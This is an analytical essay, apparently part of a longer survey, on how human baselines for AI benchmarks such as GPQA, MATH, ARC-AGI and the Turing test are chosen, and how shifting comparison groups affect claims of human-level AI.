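*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experts' score rises to 74 percent if the errors they later identified themselves are not counted. This is a reasonable estimate of what careful experts could do, but the comparison favors the experts because models are not allowed to withdraw their mistakes.

The 65 percent also combines the scores of experts who each answered questions in their own field, while the model answered questions in all three. A chemist answering the physics questions would be one of the outsiders. If the three subjects counted equally, a specialist who scored 65 percent in their own subject and 34 percent in each of the other two would average 44 percent, much closer to the model's 39.

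Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. Selecting questions this way exaggerates the gap between the two groups, since some questions qualified only because an expert guessed well or the outsiders guessed badly. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3 percent. Under the selection rule, the experts' original answers would score 100 percent, so either the figure was calculated differently or the rule had exceptions.

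The uncertainty about the experts no longer affects whether the best models outscore them. On 1 September 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* results page of Vals AI, a company that tests models, listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 95.45 percent, which is higher than every human figure for the test. Vals AI has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models because they all score near the top. The choice between outsiders and experts mattered only briefly, since the leading models passed the experts within roughly a year of the test's construction, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*.

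### Six students and five teams

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school mathematics competitions. Its human baseline comes from six university students, who had one hour to work on 20 randomly chosen problems and had to calculate by hand.

| Student | Problems solved, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Dislikes mathematics | 8 |
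| Indifferent to mathematics | 13 |
| Likes mathematics | 14 |
| Likes mathematics | 15 |
| Perfect score in a national high-school contest | 18 |
| Three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 18 |

"Human level" on MATH could thus mean 40 percent, the group's average of 72 percent, 90 percent or even 100 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues regard 100 percent as the theoretical expert level because the gold medallist lost marks only through slips in arithmetic. A calculator or a second hour might have prevented those slips. All six participants were at university, so the median adult would probably have scored below most of them.

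Twenty problems are also too few to measure one person precisely. Someone who solves 18 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent, and someone who solves 8 could have one from about 19 to 64 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues described the comparison as "rough but informative", and it was good enough for their purpose because the models of 2021 scored between 3 and 7 percent, below all six students.

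They also estimated that, on current trends, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40 percent, which they called impractical. Researchers have since moved on to much harder problems. *Soohak* (2026), a set of research-level problems, gave 79 of them to five teams of five people. Four teams were students in mathematics or computer science, most of whom had done well in olympiads, and the fifth was researchers with PhDs. The best single team was one of mathematics students with olympiad experience, which shows that a more qualified group does not always set a higher standard, even within one subject.

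*Soohak* also reports a combined score for the five teams, which counts a problem as solved if any team solved it. Only one of the models tested, Gemini 3 Pro, beat this score. The combined score is a small version of the standard that treats humanity as a single agent, and it is harder to beat than any single team's score. The teams had a time limit, while the models had a limit on tokens, the pieces of text they read and write, and neither limit can be converted exactly into the other.

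### Committees and restricted doctors

Some human baselines combine several people's answers. For the language test SuperGLUE, researchers often had five people answer each question and took the majority's answer as the human one, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). This method gave a human score of 93.6 percent on RTE, a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers also used only annotators who were at least 65 percent accurate.

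Taking a majority vote can raise the human score considerably. If five people each answer yes-or-no questions with 80 percent accuracy, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. A model that scored 90 percent would then beat each of the five but fall short of "human performance" as measured by their majority vote. The actual gain is smaller because real people tend to get the same questions wrong. Even so, the baseline still describes a panel of people who passed a screening test.

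Restrictions on the people have the opposite effect. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* discusses a 2025 study by Nori and colleagues, in which an AI system correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5 percent of 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The 21 physicians averaged 20 percent. They were generalists facing unusually difficult cases, and the researchers had barred them from using search engines or consulting colleagues. A doctor with a baffling patient would normally do both, and would often refer the patient to a specialist. The study, which came from a vendor, shows that the system beat unaided generalists by a wide margin, but it did not measure how well a hospital would do.

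The same survey describes OpenAI's GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience wrote the tasks and graded the results without knowing whether a person or a machine had produced them. The best model of 2025 equalled or beat the human expert in just under half of the tasks. Diagnosing rare diseases is too different from work such as preparing a business document for a direct comparison, but the choice of people and the way they had to work may partly explain why machines had a fourfold lead in diagnosis and fell slightly short of the experts in GDPval.

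### The average person and the person who succeeds

ARC-AGI is a series of tests of abstract reasoning that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The tasks require no language or specialist knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the series, describes them as easy for humans and hard for AI, but "easy for humans" has had several meanings.

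Two people tried the 100 private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. They scored 97 and 98 percent, and between them solved every task. According to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the 98 percent score became the "Human Panel" entry on the foundation's leaderboard. Nothing suggests that these two people were typical. In an independent study, online crowd workers averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation tasks. They received $10 for attempting five tasks, with a possible $1 bonus.

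The foundation also pointed out that, for 99 percent of tasks in the same study, at least one of the ten assigned workers found the solution. The same answers can therefore yield 64 percent, an estimate of the share of tasks an average worker solves, or 99 percent, the share that at least one person in a group of ten solves.

In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's model o3 scored 76 percent on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 tasks, or 88 percent with far more computing power. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) wrote in *ARC-AGI-2* that it had surpassed the "nominal human baseline" for the first time. That is true if the baseline is the average crowd worker, but the model scored lower than each of the two testers.

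#### ARC-AGI-2

For the second version, the foundation ran its own tests on people. Between November 2024 and May 2025, 407 participants worked alone at computers in a San Diego conference room, up to 34 at a time. They received $115 to $150 per 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task they solved. Chollet and colleagues kept a task only if two or more people had solved at least part of it within two tries. After a final round of checks, at least two people had solved each task in full.

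Five different human figures come out of these sessions.

| Human figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Tasks in the finished benchmark that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts, averaged task by task |
| 66% | Attempted test grids that people solved, after the selection of tasks |
| 62% | Attempted test grids that people solved, including those from rejected tasks |
| About 53% or lower | Average participant's result on the 120 hidden tasks used to score models |

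*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates the last figure from a chart in the technical paper, which shows that about 4.8 people solved the average task in that hidden set, and from the foundation's earlier statement that nine or ten people attempted each task. The 75 percent figure seems to be higher because it includes a large, easier set intended for training. The post acknowledges that it may have misread something. Still, its estimate is the most relevant of the five for comparing a model with an average participant, because it concerns the tasks that the models have to solve.

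The leaderboard used 100 percent, which is a poor measure of how well an individual performs. Suppose each person has an even chance of solving any task, and ten people attempt each one. The average person solves half of the tasks, but about 99 percent of the tasks will be solved by at least two people. The figure also rises with the number of people tested, even if their ability stays the same. If each person has only a one-in-five chance of solving a task, at least two out of ten will solve it 62 percent of the time. With fifty people, at least two are almost certain to solve it.

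Selection adds to this because, as the forum post points out, some very hard tasks will be included by luck. If nine people attempt a task that only one person in nine can solve, there is about a 26 percent chance that two or more will solve it, in which case the task counts as solvable by humans.

The average also has faults, which probably make it too low. Chollet and colleagues counted any task that a participant looked at for more than five seconds as an attempt. Participants had a fixed 90 minutes and earned money for each success, so they could earn the most by skipping difficult tasks. The average therefore describes people in a hurry, some of whom could have solved more tasks if they had spent longer on each one.

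When GPT-5.2 scored 52.9 percent on the hidden tasks, it roughly matched the average participant and was below every other figure in the table. Gemini Deep Think later scored 85 percent, above all of them except the 100 percent. It did far better than the average participant, but it still failed on 15 percent of tasks that humans can solve. Both statements are correct because the first compares the model with an average person, while the second counts a task as solvable by humans if at least two people out of about ten solved it.

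#### ARC-AGI-3

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that 486 members of the public took part in tests in San Francisco, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. The sessions again lasted 90 minutes and paid well over $100, plus $5 for each game solved. Participants had one attempt at each game, with a cutoff after 30 minutes. A few rushed through the games and abandoned the hard ones, and the foundation excluded their sessions. The payment scheme for ARC-AGI-2 had also encouraged this behaviour.

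The foundation again states that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two people completed each one. It has released every play of the 25 public games, and participants completed the game in 145 of those 342 plays, or 42 percent. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished the hardest. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half of the players finished. The foundation made these public games easier than the hidden ones it uses to score models.

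The score depends on efficiency as well as success. If h is the human baseline for a level, in actions, and a is the number of actions that the machine took, then:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

A machine that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline to complete a level scores 1 percent for that level, and a machine that doesn't complete it scores zero. Later levels count for more than earlier ones.

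The value of h depends on which person is used for comparison. At launch, that person was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the foundation switched to the median player on 14 April 2026 because, it explained, a lucky early choice could decide who came second. Together with a higher cap on the score for each level, the switch raised results at the time by only about half a percentage point.

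The foundation's "median player" is the median only of those who completed the level. In one public game, 12 people played and 2 finished, so the baseline for the last level has to come from one of those two. A typical participant would not have scored 100 percent. Someone who completes only three levels of a five-level game can get at most 40 percent, however efficiently they play. In the five public games that exactly ten people tried, the same rule would have limited the average participant to about 67 percent.

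When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent, below human level by any of these standards. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on hidden games with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. A harness is the software that passes information between the model and the game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, attributes the lower score to a standard harness that lets any model carry forward notes it writes for itself, and the higher score to one that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from move to move and condenses long histories. With the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 percent of levels.

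The 99.9 percent result passes the human standard whether that means the average participant or the median of the successful ones. The 62.7 percent result is below the successful players but may well be above the average participant, who could not have scored more than about 67 percent on some of the easier games. Whether 62.7 percent counts as human-level therefore depends on which people it is compared with, and the score itself depends on the harness. Even the standard harness differs from the human test conditions, because people had no scratch pad. Running it also cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or about $475 a game, while ARC Prize paid participants about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

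### When people disagree with one another

Almost everyone would accept the answers to the tests discussed so far once they saw them explained. Many benchmarks on social and moral matters lack such answers, which makes a single human score harder to interpret. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, by Ying and colleagues, tested nine of these benchmarks, on subjects including irony, dark humour, moral permissibility and other people's beliefs. The researchers took 30 items from each and collected 2,685 responses, about ten per item. The 117 participants were recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid $15 an hour.

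Participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 for each possible answer and then rated their confidence in the same way. On average, their answers agreed with the official label 69.7 percent of the time. Agreement was between 68 and 73 percent on benchmarks about fantasy, irony, dark humour, social situations and moral permissibility. It was 45 percent on a benchmark that asks whether a remark is supportive, below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

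One item from that benchmark was the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official label is "unsupportive". Participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 22, so most thought it was at least mildly supportive but differed about how much. A model that agreed with most participants and called it supportive would be marked wrong.

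Many ratings fell in the middle of the scale, and people were often confident in them rather than unsure which extreme was right. In other cases, participants split into two groups that were confident in different answers. Ying and colleagues compare this with The Dress, a photograph of a dress that some people saw as blue and black and others as white and gold. Averaging those answers would make people seem very uncertain, but hardly anyone who looked at the picture was.

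People can therefore score 70 percent on such a test because they are careless, because they disagree with one another, or because they agree with one another but not with the answer key. A model with the same score may not resemble any of these groups. Ying and colleagues recommend comparing the whole spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers. They limit this advice to tests of whether a machine is human-like, which excludes tests such as theorem proving, where there is a correct answer and copying human errors would be a fault. They chose their nine benchmarks because the subjects are open to judgement, so the 69.7 percent figure may not be typical of AI benchmarks.

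### More people and different people

Two kinds of error affect a human baseline. Sampling error arises because researchers test only some members of a group, who may happen to be better or worse than the rest. Testing more people reduces it. The other error comes from testing a different group from the one the claim is about, and adding more people from that group does not reduce it.

Suppose a claim concerns population P but the researchers draw their participants at random from population S. Then:

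expected squared error = (μ_S − μ_P)² + σ²/n

Here μ_S and μ_P are the average scores of populations S and P, σ is the standard deviation of scores within S, and n is the number of participants. Only the second term shrinks as n grows.

On GPQA, outsiders averaged 34 percent and experts 65, a difference of 31 points. If the standard deviation among outsiders were 15 points, the typical sampling error of their average would be 4.7 points with ten participants and 0.5 with a thousand. Testing a thousand outsiders would therefore give an excellent estimate of how outsiders do, but that estimate would still be 31 points too low for experts.

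The number of participants is a poor guide to the quality of a baseline. On ARC-AGI-1, the forum post reports 1,729 crowd workers in the independent study, while *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) counts 316 people on the public evaluation tasks. The smaller number would make the workers' average somewhat less certain, but crowd workers would not be a representative sample of humanity in either case.

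Nearly all the groups in these studies are convenience samples, people who were easy to reach: workers on Mechanical Turk and Prolific, university students, and residents of two Californian cities who were available for a paid session. ARC Prize calls its testers for each game a "small uncontrolled panel". Ying and colleagues warn that online platforms make it cheaper to gather responses but may introduce their own biases.

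The human samples used for comparison contain too many people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Psychologists call these societies "WEIRD", a term from *The weirdest people in the world?*, a 2010 article by Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan. Ying and colleagues cite the article for the point that culture affects people's values, expectations and experiences, and through them their decisions. If a moral benchmark takes its human answers from one country, a model that answers as people do elsewhere may look less human than one that shares that country's views. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) similarly warns researchers not to treat a model's responses as "universal" human behaviour, or to assume that its results in English hold for other languages.

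How much the choice of people matters depends on the test. MMLU draws on exams for American doctors and lawyers, so an excellent lawyer from Japan might do badly on its legal questions. ARC-AGI leaves out language and cultural symbols to avoid such effects. On ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between people's results and their occupation, programming skill or mathematical background. This is some evidence that the choice of people matters less there than on a test of knowledge. But those people had all agreed to spend 90 minutes on puzzles at a computer in San Diego, so the finding doesn't show how people who stayed away would have done.

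Readers can judge these effects only if researchers describe the people they tested. Besides details of pay and expertise, *STREAM (ChemBio)* requires developers to report how many people took part and what resources they had during the test, or to explain why there is no human baseline. Developers must also explain any human figure that is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's. If the standard also covered ARC-AGI-2, the foundation would have had to explain why its leaderboard compared a model's score with the share of tasks that at least two people had solved.

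## How the comparison group changes after machines succeed

When GPQA appeared in late 2023, the best model already outscored skilled people from outside the field but was far behind the experts. Whether it had reached human level depended on which group it was compared with. As models improve, people who want to claim or deny that a model is "human level" can switch to another group and keep using the same term.

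Suppose that novices typically score 20 on some test, ordinary adults 40, professionals 60, champions 80 and teams of champions 90, while a machine improves over four years. (The numbers are invented.)

| Year | Machine's score | Strongest group it beats | Weakest group that beats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Novices | Adults |
| 2 | 50 | Adults | Professionals |
| 3 | 70 | Professionals | Champions |
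| 4 | 85 | Champions | Teams of champions |

Every year, a critic who uses the last column can correctly say that the machine is still below human level, while an enthusiast who uses the third column can correctly say that it has reached that level. They would have to agree only if the machine scored below 20 or above 90.

Once a machine has beaten novices, it often makes sense to test it against professionals, because another trial against novices would teach researchers little. But it is misleading to report a loss to professionals as if the machine had never met the earlier standard. Researchers can report both results by saying, for example, that the machine beats the median adult and loses to the median professional.

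### Solving and replacing benchmarks

Changing the tasks can have the same effect as changing the people. In the challenge-solve-and-replace pattern that Hernández-Orallo describes, researchers retire benchmarks on which machines outperform humans. As a result, machines tend to score below humans on the benchmarks in active use, however much the machines have improved.

He blames the human benchmark, which gives little guidance once a machine has passed it. In image recognition, people write the labels used as correct answers. A system can outscore the average person only where that person disagrees with other people's labels, so it is unclear what "superhuman" vision would mean on such a test.

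Games can be scored without human labels, but Hernández-Orallo finds comparing machines with humans no more meaningful there. One program reached the Pac-Man maximum of 999,990 points, against estimates of 15,693 for an average human player and 266,330 for the best. That is about 64 times the average and nearly 4 times the best, but these ratios depend on how the game awards points, which is arbitrary. If it gave every player a million points for starting, the machine's ratio to the best human would fall from 3.8 to 1.6, even though nobody played differently.

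### The Turing test

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. People later treated this forecast as a pass mark, but Turing did not say that fooling 30 percent of judges would amount to human-level intelligence.

In June 2014 the program Eugene Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled 33 percent of its interrogators in five minutes, according to The Conversation's *Is passing a Turing Test a true measure of artificial intelligence?*. Kevin Warwick, who organised the event, declared that the program had passed the Turing test because it fooled more than 30 percent, as Vice's *Sorry, Internet, a Computer Didn’t Actually ‘Pass’ the Turing Test* reported.

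The programmers lowered the human standard by choosing to imitate a child writing in a second language. Judges would expect broken English and gaps in general knowledge from such a child, but would find them suspicious in an educated adult. The threshold for passing was also low. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) objected that Turing's criterion was indistinguishability, and that judges who are right two times out of three can evidently tell the machine from a human. WNYC's *The Turing Test Is Not What You Think It Is* compared the critics to people who feel that a football team that won on penalties did not really win.

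Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, later ran a series of more careful tests. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), which reported the earliest, found that judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7 percent of games when given its most successful instructions, and took real people for humans in 66 percent. It concluded that GPT-4 fell short of the human baseline. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) reported 54 percent for GPT-4 and 67 percent for people, and called this the first robust demonstration that a machine had passed a two-player version of the test.

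The gap between GPT-4 and people had narrowed only from about 16 points to 13, and GPT-4 fell short of real people both times. But judges who talked to it were right about half the time in each case, roughly as often as if they had tossed a coin. Whether GPT-4 succeeded therefore depended on whether it was compared with people or with chance.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by returning to three players. Each judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The rates at which judges chose the machine and the person must add up to 100 percent, so a machine chosen 50 percent of the time does as well as the human players, and judges do no better than if they had guessed at random. The participants were 126 of the university's undergraduates and 158 people recruited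 online through Prolific. Judges chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time and the actual human 27 percent of the time. They chose Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, 56 percent of the time.

Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without that character, the rates at which judges picked them as the human fell to 36 and 38 percent. Judges therefore identified the machine correctly 64 and 62 percent of the time, so the models still met Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70 percent of the time, though they did not match people. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, met neither standard, because judges picked it as the human only 23 percent of the time.

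#### Reactions to the 2025 result

In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, Gary Marcus responded that the bar had been artificially low. He wrote that it is possible to fool many people briefly, but that this "doesn't mean you could fool a trained judge for hours". His standard replaces Turing's average interrogator with an expert. Marcus also wrote that ChatGPT lost to ELIZA when it was not told to play a character. That was true of the older GPT-4o, which was judged human 21 percent of the time compared with ELIZA's 23 percent, but not of GPT-4.5.

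A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* also wanted stricter conditions before anyone called the test passed. Another reader quoted Turing's forecast, which specified an average interrogator and five minutes of questioning. The first commenter had not known Turing was so specific and conceded that AI had apparently passed his version, but still thought a stricter one would be more useful for recognising AGI. This is a good way to revise a standard, because it acknowledges the success under the old one.

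Jones and Bergen tested one of the stricter conditions, longer conversations, in a replication with 205 new participants, which Dolan (2026) describes in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Conversations lasted fifteen minutes, three times as long as before. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human 59 percent of the time, Llama 3.1 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. The extra time was not enough to expose GPT-5 or Llama 3.1, though fifteen minutes is still far short of hours. None of the judges in these experiments had been trained for the role, and Dolan mentions computer scientists as a group to test next.

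Speakers at a Royal Society meeting in London in October 2025 agreed that it was time to retire the Turing test because people are too easy to fool, according to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test* in Communications of the ACM. The computer scientist Wendy Hall thought Turing had overestimated human intelligence. Bergen now says that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Judges looked for typing errors, informality and ignorance of some topics, none of which has much to do with reasoning.

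Demands for a longer test predate 2025. In *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002), the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet on whether a computer would pass by the end of 2029. Three judges would interview the computer and three people for two hours each. To pass, the computer would have to convince at least two judges that it was human and match or exceed the median humanness rank of at least two of the three people. The five-minute result did not settle the bet. In late October 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, put the chance of success at 85 percent.

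### Persuasion

In persuasion research, the comparison group changed from online workers to world champions within a few years. Early chatbots were about as persuasive as ordinary people, and a system that competed against professional debaters could not match them. More recent studies suggested that AI had become at least as persuasive as online workers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, therefore looked for stronger opponents.

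Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the resulting opinions with those of participants who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

| Human persuaders | Number | Basic hourly pay | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
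|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win up to £1,000. Some then returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI was still more persuasive than every group, and no individual's estimated persuasiveness was higher than the AI's.

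A more prestigious comparison group did not always perform better. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers, but they were no more persuasive than the online workers who had done well in the tournament. The typed format may have put them at a disadvantage, since canvassers usually speak to people. In a separate experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years asked participants to give the charity part of a £1 bonus. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

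The result also depends on how much and how fast the AI may write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted result matters more to a political campaign choosing between a chatbot and paid staff, because the campaign would have no reason to limit the chatbot. The restricted version is a fairer test of whether the AI argues better when it writes the same amount.

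Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the participants who answered again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI would therefore still be ahead if a critic replaced immediate persuasion with lasting persuasion as the standard.

Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the groups they tested. This caveat is fair, because "expert humans" include more than debaters and canvassers. Anyone who wants to say that AI has not yet reached human level can also use salespeople, negotiators or politicians as the next comparison.

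### Competition mathematics

In 2021, comparing machines with any of the six university students who tried the MATH problems would have shown that the machines were far behind. As models improved, attention moved to the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for each country's best high-school students.

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems together had solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. By the company's account they earned 28 of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. But the systems matched silver medalists only under much easier conditions. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

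A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each claimed 35 points, the minimum for gold, for models that worked in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. The olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its own, so the contest did not confirm its score. Graders also can't tell from a proof how much computing was used to produce it.

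About a tenth of the contestants won gold, and five had perfect scores, so the models were better than most of an exceptional group but worse than its best members. By 2026, researchers were comparing models with teams of people on the research-level problems in *Soohak*. Within five years, the comparison group had changed from a student who disliked mathematics to teams that included mathematicians with PhDs.

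### Legg against Marcus

In 2023, Shane Legg and Gary Marcus disagreed over whether the standard for AGI had been raised or lowered. Legg said that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do, and he thought it was not far off. When he complained that others had raised the bar, Marcus compared Legg's standard to a basketball rim lowered from ten feet to seven.

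Marcus had some evidence for this. Eighteen months earlier, before the excitement about language models, he had offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive. Ordinary people without training could not meet two of his criteria, yet by his account the field generally thought the criteria reasonable. He had also proposed a definition that required intelligence as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence, and he saw no disagreement from Legg at the time.

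That earlier agreement proves less than Marcus suggests, because his definition did not specify which humans machines should be compared with. Legg could have had a typical person in mind and Marcus a competent professional, and the wording would not have revealed the difference. The difference appeared only when machines came close enough to a typical person's ability for it to matter.

Marcus also makes Legg's standard sound easier than it is. He describes it as beating the average untrained human on "many tasks", but Legg wrote "virtually all". Very few people are above the median at nearly everything, so a machine that met Legg's standard would have a breadth that hardly any person has. Each man is right, by his own measure, that the other's standard is strange. Marcus's would exclude most people, and a machine could meet Legg's while being worse than a professional at every professional's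 job.

### When a revision is justified

Charniak and McDermott (2007), in *Level-headed*, deny that human-level intelligence is a well-defined goal and predict that the mileposts will keep moving as cognitive scientists learn more about thinking and computation. (Hernández-Orallo credits the paper to Drew McDermott alone.) On this view, a changing standard may be a sign that the field is learning. Their example was a computer that solves brain teasers as well as the average scientist. They thought this would be fun but would overlook the role of language in everything people do. Large language models have since made much progress with language, and in 2023 Marcus was asking for reasoning, planning and factual accuracy.

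The prediction cannot excuse every change, because anyone who dislikes a result can claim to have learned something from it. Three questions help to separate a justified revision from goalpost-moving:

- Did someone state the old standard in advance?
- Did it fail to measure what people claimed it measured?
- Would the critics have made the same change if the machine had failed?

Critics can only move a standard that someone has already stated; otherwise they are proposing a new one. Anyone who claims that the standard failed needs to identify a specific fault, such as questions that a system could answer by a shortcut. It is harder to establish whether critics would have changed the standard even if machines had not succeeded, but it helps to know whether they raised the objection while machines were still failing.

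Judged by these questions, Marcus did not move the goalposts on the Turing test. In 2014 he had already described Goostman's success as fooling people, and *Am I Human?* (Marcus, 2017) denied that the test marked the arrival of machine intelligence. He also cites Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford, who said in 1995 that passing it was not a sensible goal for AI. Someone who accepted the test until 2025 and only then noticed that judges are gullible has a weaker case, because ELIZA had shown this in the 1960s.

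Kurzweil is an even clearer example of good faith. He had bet that a computer would pass, so he had good reason to welcome Goostman, but he found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). Warwick's announcement does badly on the same questions. The 30 percent figure was on record as a forecast, but a program that judges can usually identify is not indistinguishable from a person.

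Hauser's *Look who's moving the goal posts now*, from 2001, shows how a standard can lose support by passing even if its defenders are consistent. Hauser had counted computers' failure at the imitation game in the game's favour. But if failure makes it more likely that a test is apt, success must make it less likely, since the initial probability is an average of the two possibilities, weighted by their chances:

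P(apt) = P(apt | fail) × P(fail) + P(apt | pass) × P(pass)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the test is apt, and a 90 percent chance that machines will fail it if it is apt, but only a 50 percent chance if it isn't. A failure would raise the probability that the test is apt to 81 percent, and a pass would lower it to 32 percent. Someone who reasoned this way in 2001 would be consistent in doubting the test after 2025, provided they had said in advance that a pass would count against it.

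Hauser also considered Turing's forecast that people would come to speak of machines as thinking without qualms. He judged that it had come true and took this as growing support for the idea that computers would eventually think at a human level. This is weak evidence about machines, because the way people speak can change for other reasons. But it does show that not every standard rose, since people had become more willing to describe computers as thinking while computers still could not pass the imitation game.

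Hackenburg and colleagues specified their comparisons for persuasion before collecting the data. AI met the standard of beating elite debaters, and a later loss to politicians would not change that, but would show only that debaters had been a poor stand-in for all experts. In mathematics, it is reasonable to say that an olympiad medal does not show research ability, because the contest never measured it. Using that as a reason to deny that a machine is good at olympiad problems would be moving the goalposts.

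The question of what critics would have done if a system had failed is hard to apply to replaced benchmarks. Researchers often discover that a test allows shortcuts only because a system has scored suspiciously well. Nobody would have looked if the system had failed, but the fault is real and the revision is justified. However, if researchers examine tests closely only after machines succeed, they will repair the tests that are too easy for machines and keep those that wrongly mark machines down, for example because of mistakes in the answer key.

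### The same group with different abilities

The people in a comparison group can change even when its name stays the same. "Adults", "graduates" and "average interrogators" refer to different people in different decades, so a machine's performance relative to them can rise or fall even if the machine doesn't change.

Average scores on intelligence tests rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it. Publishers periodically renorm the tests to keep the average at 100, so people need more correct answers to get the same IQ. At three points a decade, the rise over fifty years would be 15 points, or one standard deviation. A machine that matched the median adult at the start and gave the same answers fifty years later would be at only the 16th percentile. The rise has since stopped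 or reversed in some countries, and researchers disagree about its causes and about how much of it reflects a general improvement in thinking.

More schooling is one likely cause. It raises the standard for matching adults on tests of taught skills, but it can lower the standard for matching graduates. Suppose universities admit people strictly by test score. When they admit the top 10 percent of the population, the median graduate is at the 95th percentile, with an IQ of about 125. When they admit the top 40 percent, the median graduate is at the 80th percentile, with an IQ of about 113. A machine can then match the typical graduate with a lower score, even though nobody has become less able. Real universities select less strictly by score, so the effect would be smaller.

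The judges in a Turing test can change too. Jones and Bergen found in 2023 that judges who knew more about language models, and those who had played more games, were better at detecting the machine. The average judge today has probably used a chatbot, unlike anyone in 1950. A machine that passes now may therefore have met a harder standard than the one Turing imagined, even if the judge's instructions are the same.

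AI tools can also change the people whom researchers compare with AI. After practising with the system that had beaten them, Hackenburg's debaters wrote 19 percent more words per message and made 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. In board games, exposure to superhuman programs has improved human play. But people who depend on such tools may also lose practice. Their unaided scores would then fall, and a machine would overtake them without improving.

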